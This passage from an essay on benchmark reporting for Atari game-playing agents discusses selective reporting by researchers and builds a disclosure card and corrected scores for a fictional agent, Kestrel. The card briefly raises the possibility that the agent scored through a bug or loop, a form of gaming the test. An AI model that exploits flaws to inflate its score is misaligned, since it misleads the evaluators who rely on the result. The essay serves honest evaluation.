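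### Rules that don't suit a new kind of agent

A fixed procedure can also penalise an agent for working differently. Machado and colleagues average scores over training, which lowers the result for an agent that explores a lot while it learns. Toromanoff and colleagues require the same conditions in training and testing, which would have excluded the original Go-Explore because it explored in games without added randomness.

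Labelled categories deal with most of this objection. Developers can report one result under the standard rules and another under the conditions that suit their agent, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. If an agent can't run under the standard rules, its developers can explain why and compare it with methods that have the same advantages. But if there are too many categories, every agent could come first in a category of its own.

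### Following the rules and still gaming the test

Even under good rules, a team could try several training lengths, averages and subsets of games, then report only the combination that favoured its agent, along with an interval and every game setting. Patterson and colleagues warn against this and advise researchers to write down their hypothesis and experimental details before they start. Publishing the score of every run also helps, because readers can check whether the result depends on the choice of average.

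Reviewers who reject any method that doesn't beat the latest score give researchers a strong reason to keep tuning for the same games. Patterson and colleagues would rather use a familiar benchmark to check that a new method isn't broken, and judge the method by what else the experiments reveal. New or hidden games make it harder to tune for the test, but they don't stop a team from selecting which results to publish.

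### A reporting card

A short card next to each headline score would let readers see most of these problems at once. The card below is for a fictional Atari agent, Kestrel, whose developers say it "reaches 310% of human performance and beats Rainbow".

| Item | What Kestrel's developers disclose | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Kestrel plays better than people and learns better than Rainbow | Each claim needs its own evidence |
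| 2. Games | Eight, including three used for tuning | Only five games test the chosen settings fairly |
| 3. Human reference | The 2015 tester, who played for at most five minutes | 100% is roughly a newcomer's level |
| 4. Runs | Five per game; the headline uses the best one in each | The average over all runs is 258% |
| 5. Checkpoint | The last 100 training episodes | No correction needed |
| 6. Training | 1 billion frames per game; Rainbow had 200 million | The lead over Rainbow could come from extra training |
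| 7. Tuning | 200 trials for Kestrel, none for Rainbow | The lead could also come from tuning |
| 8. Controls | Frameskip of 4, reduced action list, life signal in training | Kestrel had hints that SABER forbids |
| 9. Time limit | 30 minutes, with scores also saved at five | The average at five minutes is 145% |
| 10. Randomness | Up to 30 idle turns at the start, no sticky actions | Kestrel may have memorised its moves |
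| 11. Exploits | Nobody watched the highest-scoring games | Some points may come from a bug or loop |
| 12. Uncertainty | No interval, but a file with every score | Readers can calculate an interval themselves |

For a language model, developers would report the harness, tools, reasoning effort and cost instead of the frame budget and controls, and would say whether the games were public.

Kestrel's saved scores show where the 310% came from. The developers used games B, C and D for tuning:

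| Game | Best run, 30 minutes | Average run, 30 minutes | Average run, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,240% | 1,080% | 180% |
| B | 420% | 350% | 350% |
| C | 260% | 210% | 210% |
| D | 190% | 150% | 150% |
| E | 140% | 110% | 110% |
| F | 110% | 80% | 80% |
| G | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| H | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| **Mean** | **310%** | **258%** | **145%** |

Using all five runs lowers the mean from 310% to 258%. Giving Kestrel the same five minutes as the human tester lowers it to 145%, entirely because of game A, in which Kestrel almost never dies. Leaving out the three tuning games gives (180 + 110 + 80 + 55 + 25) / 5 = 90%. On these five games, which test it most fairly, Kestrel scores slightly below the tester on average and is ahead in only two.

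The order of these corrections affects how important each one looks. If the developers had left out the tuning games first, the mean would have risen to 322%, because game A would have counted for more. A team that discloses only one or two items could therefore make its headline score look more reliable than it is.

The remaining items can't be corrected with arithmetic. To find out whether Kestrel memorised its moves, the developers could first test the saved agents with sticky actions, which requires no new training. If the scores collapsed, even the 90% would be weak evidence of how well Kestrel reacts to the game. The comparison with Rainbow needs a larger experiment, in which both agents get the same number of frames, the same game settings and similar tuning. Until someone runs it, Kestrel's results don't show which method learns better.
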